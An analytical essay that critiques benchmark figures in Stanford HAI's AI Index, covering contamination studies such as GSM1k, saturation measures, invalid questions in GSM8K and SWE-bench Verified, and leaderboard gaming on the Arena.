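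Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) could not inspect the models' training data, so for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* they commissioned GSM1k, a new test of the same kind. If a model does clearly better on the old problems than on the new ones, part of its score probably comes from having seen the old problems, or very similar ones, in training.

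The comparison only works if the two tests are equally hard. The writers looked at three GSM8K problems before writing each new one, which had to take the same number of steps. They didn't use a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answer was different. The team also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. It kept 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

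The new problems seem to have matched the old ones well. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones. If anything, the new test was slightly easier, which would make contamination harder to detect.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, but the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. HAI's summary is fair in that many models were affected, but it omits that the leading ones were not. This omission matters because HAI's main chart shows only the best score of each year.

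Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. The team leans towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. If they are right, a contaminated model can show no drop because it can solve the problems without the leaked answers. Contamination would then be less of a concern for grade school arithmetic than for harder tests, where leading models still fail many questions and a leaked answer would help.

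Leaks, too, are probably only part of the explanation. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had seen it, tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, assigned the text a fairly low probability. Developers may also train on problems that resemble a benchmark, or release whichever version of a model scores best on it. Both practices raise the score without any test question leaking.

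An 8% drop is small compared with a gain of 49 percentage points on GPQA. Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems. But a drop of this size is larger than AI's 2.5-point lead over people on MMLU, so contamination could easily change the year in which AI appears to pass a human baseline.

### Fresh questions and private tests

As a remedy, Stanford HAI points to LiveBench, whose creators regularly add questions from sources that models are unlikely to have seen. But scores from different years then come from different questions, so HAI could not simply plot LiveBench next to MMLU. A rise in LiveBench scores could mean that the models improved or that the new questions were easier.

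Test developers can also keep the questions private. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) checked whether this helps. They studied 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated. Older tests were saturated more often. Tests that experts put together took longer to saturate, but private tests did not. If leaked answers were the main reason scores reach the top, public tests should have saturated faster. However, only 4 of the 60 tests were private, so the comparison could miss even a large difference.

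The figure of "nearly half" depends heavily on how the team measures saturation. They compare the best model with the fifth best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means noise could explain the whole difference. To keep very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. If the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth best scores 88%, the index is about 0.41, which they call moderate saturation. If they used all 10,000 questions in the calculation, the index would be practically zero.

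When the team repeated the analysis with the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although their order changed little. The finding that older tests are more saturated is therefore more reliable than the count of 29. The index also does not take into account how high the scores are, so five models stuck at 40% could count as saturating a test, although they would not under HAI's definition.

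### What "error rates up to 42%" refers to

The figure in the 2026 highlight comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). Stanford HAI says the paper's review found rates of invalid questions "ranging from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K", but HAI has misread the 42% figure. If 42% of GSM8K were invalid, the test would be nearly worthless.

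Truong and colleagues looked for questions with suspicious patterns of answers. On a sound test, models that do well overall should also do better on each single question. If the strong models miss a question that the weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong. The team ranked the questions on nine benchmarks this way, and experts examined the 50 most suspicious on each. The result is the precision at 50:

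precision@50 = 100 × (invalid questions among the 50 ÷ 50)

This measures the share of questions flagged by the method that were faulty, not the share of faulty questions in the whole test. The numbers beside the bars in the original chart are counts, as stated in its caption and a Stanford AI Lab blog post. HAI's chart has the same axis label, "Precision@50", but presents the numbers as percentages. Its values of 9%, 23% and 31% are impossible for a sample of 50, because each question accounts for 2%.

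So 42 of the 50 most suspicious GSM8K questions were invalid, which is 84%. HAI even gives the 84% in its next sentence, as the precision of the method, apparently without noticing that it describes the same 42 questions. These are the figures for six of the nine tests:

| Benchmark | Figure in the 2026 edition | Invalid among the 50 inspected | Questions in the test | Minimum share of the test that is invalid |
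|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42% | 42 (84%) | 997 | 4.2% |
| MMLU, five subjects | 31% | 31 (62%) | 565 | 5.5% |
| ThaiExam (Thai school and finance exams) | 26% | 26 (52%) | 560 | 4.6% |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 23% | 23 (46%) | 998 | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench (safety rules) | 9% | 9 (18%) | 5,693 | 0.2% |
| MMLU high school math | 2% | 2 (4%) | 271 | 0.7% |

The last column is a minimum because the experts did not check the other questions. A better estimate for GSM8K is about 10%, since earlier reviewers had marked 88 of the 997 questions as invalid and the new review added 16. (Truong and colleagues also give a rate of "approximately 5%", which doesn't match their count of 88.) Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a December news article on the same study, reports that as many as 5% of questions are invalid. HAI published a figure of 42% the following April.

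Some of the faults are mistakes in the answer key. In one GSM8K problem, four girls raise money for a carnival. The correct total is $2,180, but the answer key lists $2,280 because its author added the wrong amount for one of them. Other faults come from the grading program. A problem about popsicles and ice cream has the answer 7, but the program marked "$7.00" as wrong. Among the first 100 GSM8K questions, the team found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of grading. These grading faults come from the software behind the HELM leaderboard, not from GSM8K, so a developer with a better grading program would avoid them.

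Faults like these mostly lower scores, but they can also change how models rank, especially when the models are close together. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the earlier reviewers' corrections and second from the top after them. A claim that a particular model leads is therefore much easier to overturn than a claim that models have improved.

A very high score on a faulty test can be a bad sign. If a perfect model's answers never matched the key on GSM8K's invalid questions, it would score about 90%, yet Zhang and colleagues report that the top models were already above 95% in mid-2024. The difference is probably mostly due to ambiguous questions whose intended answer is obvious. But a model that answers $2,280 to the carnival problem has either made the same mistake as the question's author or been exposed to the answer key.

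### BetterBench and missing error bars

Stanford HAI also covers BetterBench, a review of 24 prominent benchmarks. Of these, 14 did not report statistical significance and 17 lacked scripts for repeating the results. BetterBench proposed 46 criteria for designing, implementing, documenting and maintaining a benchmark. MMLU scored poorly on these criteria, and GPQA scored much better.

GPQA still saturated within about three years, so good design doesn't guarantee that a test will last. The criteria cover whether other researchers can understand and repeat an evaluation, which is useful but doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low.

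Without error bars, readers can't tell how much of a gap between two scores could be luck. Suppose two equally good models each have an even chance on every question of a 198-question test, the size of GPQA Diamond. Luck alone will usually put a few points between them, and about one time in twenty the gap will be roughly 10 points or more. Luck could therefore explain many of the small leads that developers announce, but not a gain of 49 points.

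### Faults and leaks in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to get rid of faulty problems. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

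The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test was to blame. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required the solution to be written in one way. One test calls a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct patch fails if it uses another name. In 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't ask for. For example, one description reports a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check the fixes for two other bugs.

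The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble solving, so it is not an error rate for the whole test, just as the 84% is not one for GSM8K. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If none of these were solvable, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the best result at the time. The top model in HAI's 2026 edition failed about 116 problems, and faulty tests could account for as many as 82 of those failures.

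Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included a parameter that the tests require but the problem description doesn't, and correctly linked it to version 4.1 of Django, a widely used web framework. The model had evidently learned this from the release notes.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question an OpenAI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. All three could reproduce the official fix or details of the description for some problems. Gemini reproduced parts of both when given only a problem's ID number.

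This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points they gained from it. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months, so OpenAI's advice to ignore small gains near the top is reasonable. But 6.2 points is less than a tenth of the 67-point gain that HAI reported for 2024. Leaks may also have helped with many ordinary problems, but they would have to account for hundreds of solutions to explain most of that gain. OpenAI itself says the test gave a strong signal of progress when it was new.

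HAI published its 2026 edition about two months after OpenAI's announcement, and SWE-bench Verified still appears in the report's first takeaway. OpenAI has switched to SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

### Company scores and the Arena

Even a sound test can produce misleading scores if developers run it under different conditions. When Google launched Gemini Ultra, it reported an MMLU score from a chain-of-thought prompt, which makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Other developers had not used this technique, so Stanford HAI considers comparisons with their scores unreliable. Developers' MMLU scores also differ from independent ones by up to five points. These gaps are too small to explain the 64-point rise on MMLU since 2019, but they could easily cause the wrong company to be ranked first.

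The Arena has no answer key to leak, but companies can still gain an advantage. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that companies may be able to test several versions of a model privately and that some get more data from the platform than others. They also show that training on Arena-style conversations improves results on tests derived from the Arena.

Testing many versions of a model can raise a company's top rating even if no version is better than the rest. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will on average be about 15 points too high. Only 22 points separated the four leading companies in March 2026, so an error of that size could change which of them came first, but it could not produce the 181-point rise in the top rating since early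 2023. Training on Arena-style data might inflate ratings further, but HAI gives no figure for it.

The highlight that questions the Arena comes directly after three others that depend on it but include no such caution. Those three report that the leading companies have converged, that closed models lead open ones, and that the gap between the United States and China has nearly disappeared. The last two findings rest on leads of 49 and 39 points, which are larger than the lead in the invented example but not large enough for HAI to ignore the problem.

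Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case of alleged gaming. Critics said that Meta had tuned special variants to rank higher on leaderboards and might have trained the model on test data. Meta disputed this, and HAI takes no side. The dispute has little bearing on the record scores, because Meta's rating in March 2026 was 168 points below the leader's.

Stanford HAI's response to these problems is inconsistent. In the 2025 subsection, it criticizes the wider community for accepting companies' scores at face value, but two pages later it says it assumes those scores are accurate. It says it continues to report benchmarks because they are important for tracking technical progress, and argues that researchers have made major advances because they could compare methods on the same test. That is a good reason to use benchmarks, but it doesn't justify trusting the companies' own results.

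The assumption has also become harder to check. Stanford HAI wrote in 2026 that the most capable models are now among the least transparent. Its 2026 SWE-bench Verified chart at least uses a common scaffold, so the scores don't depend on each company's own setup.
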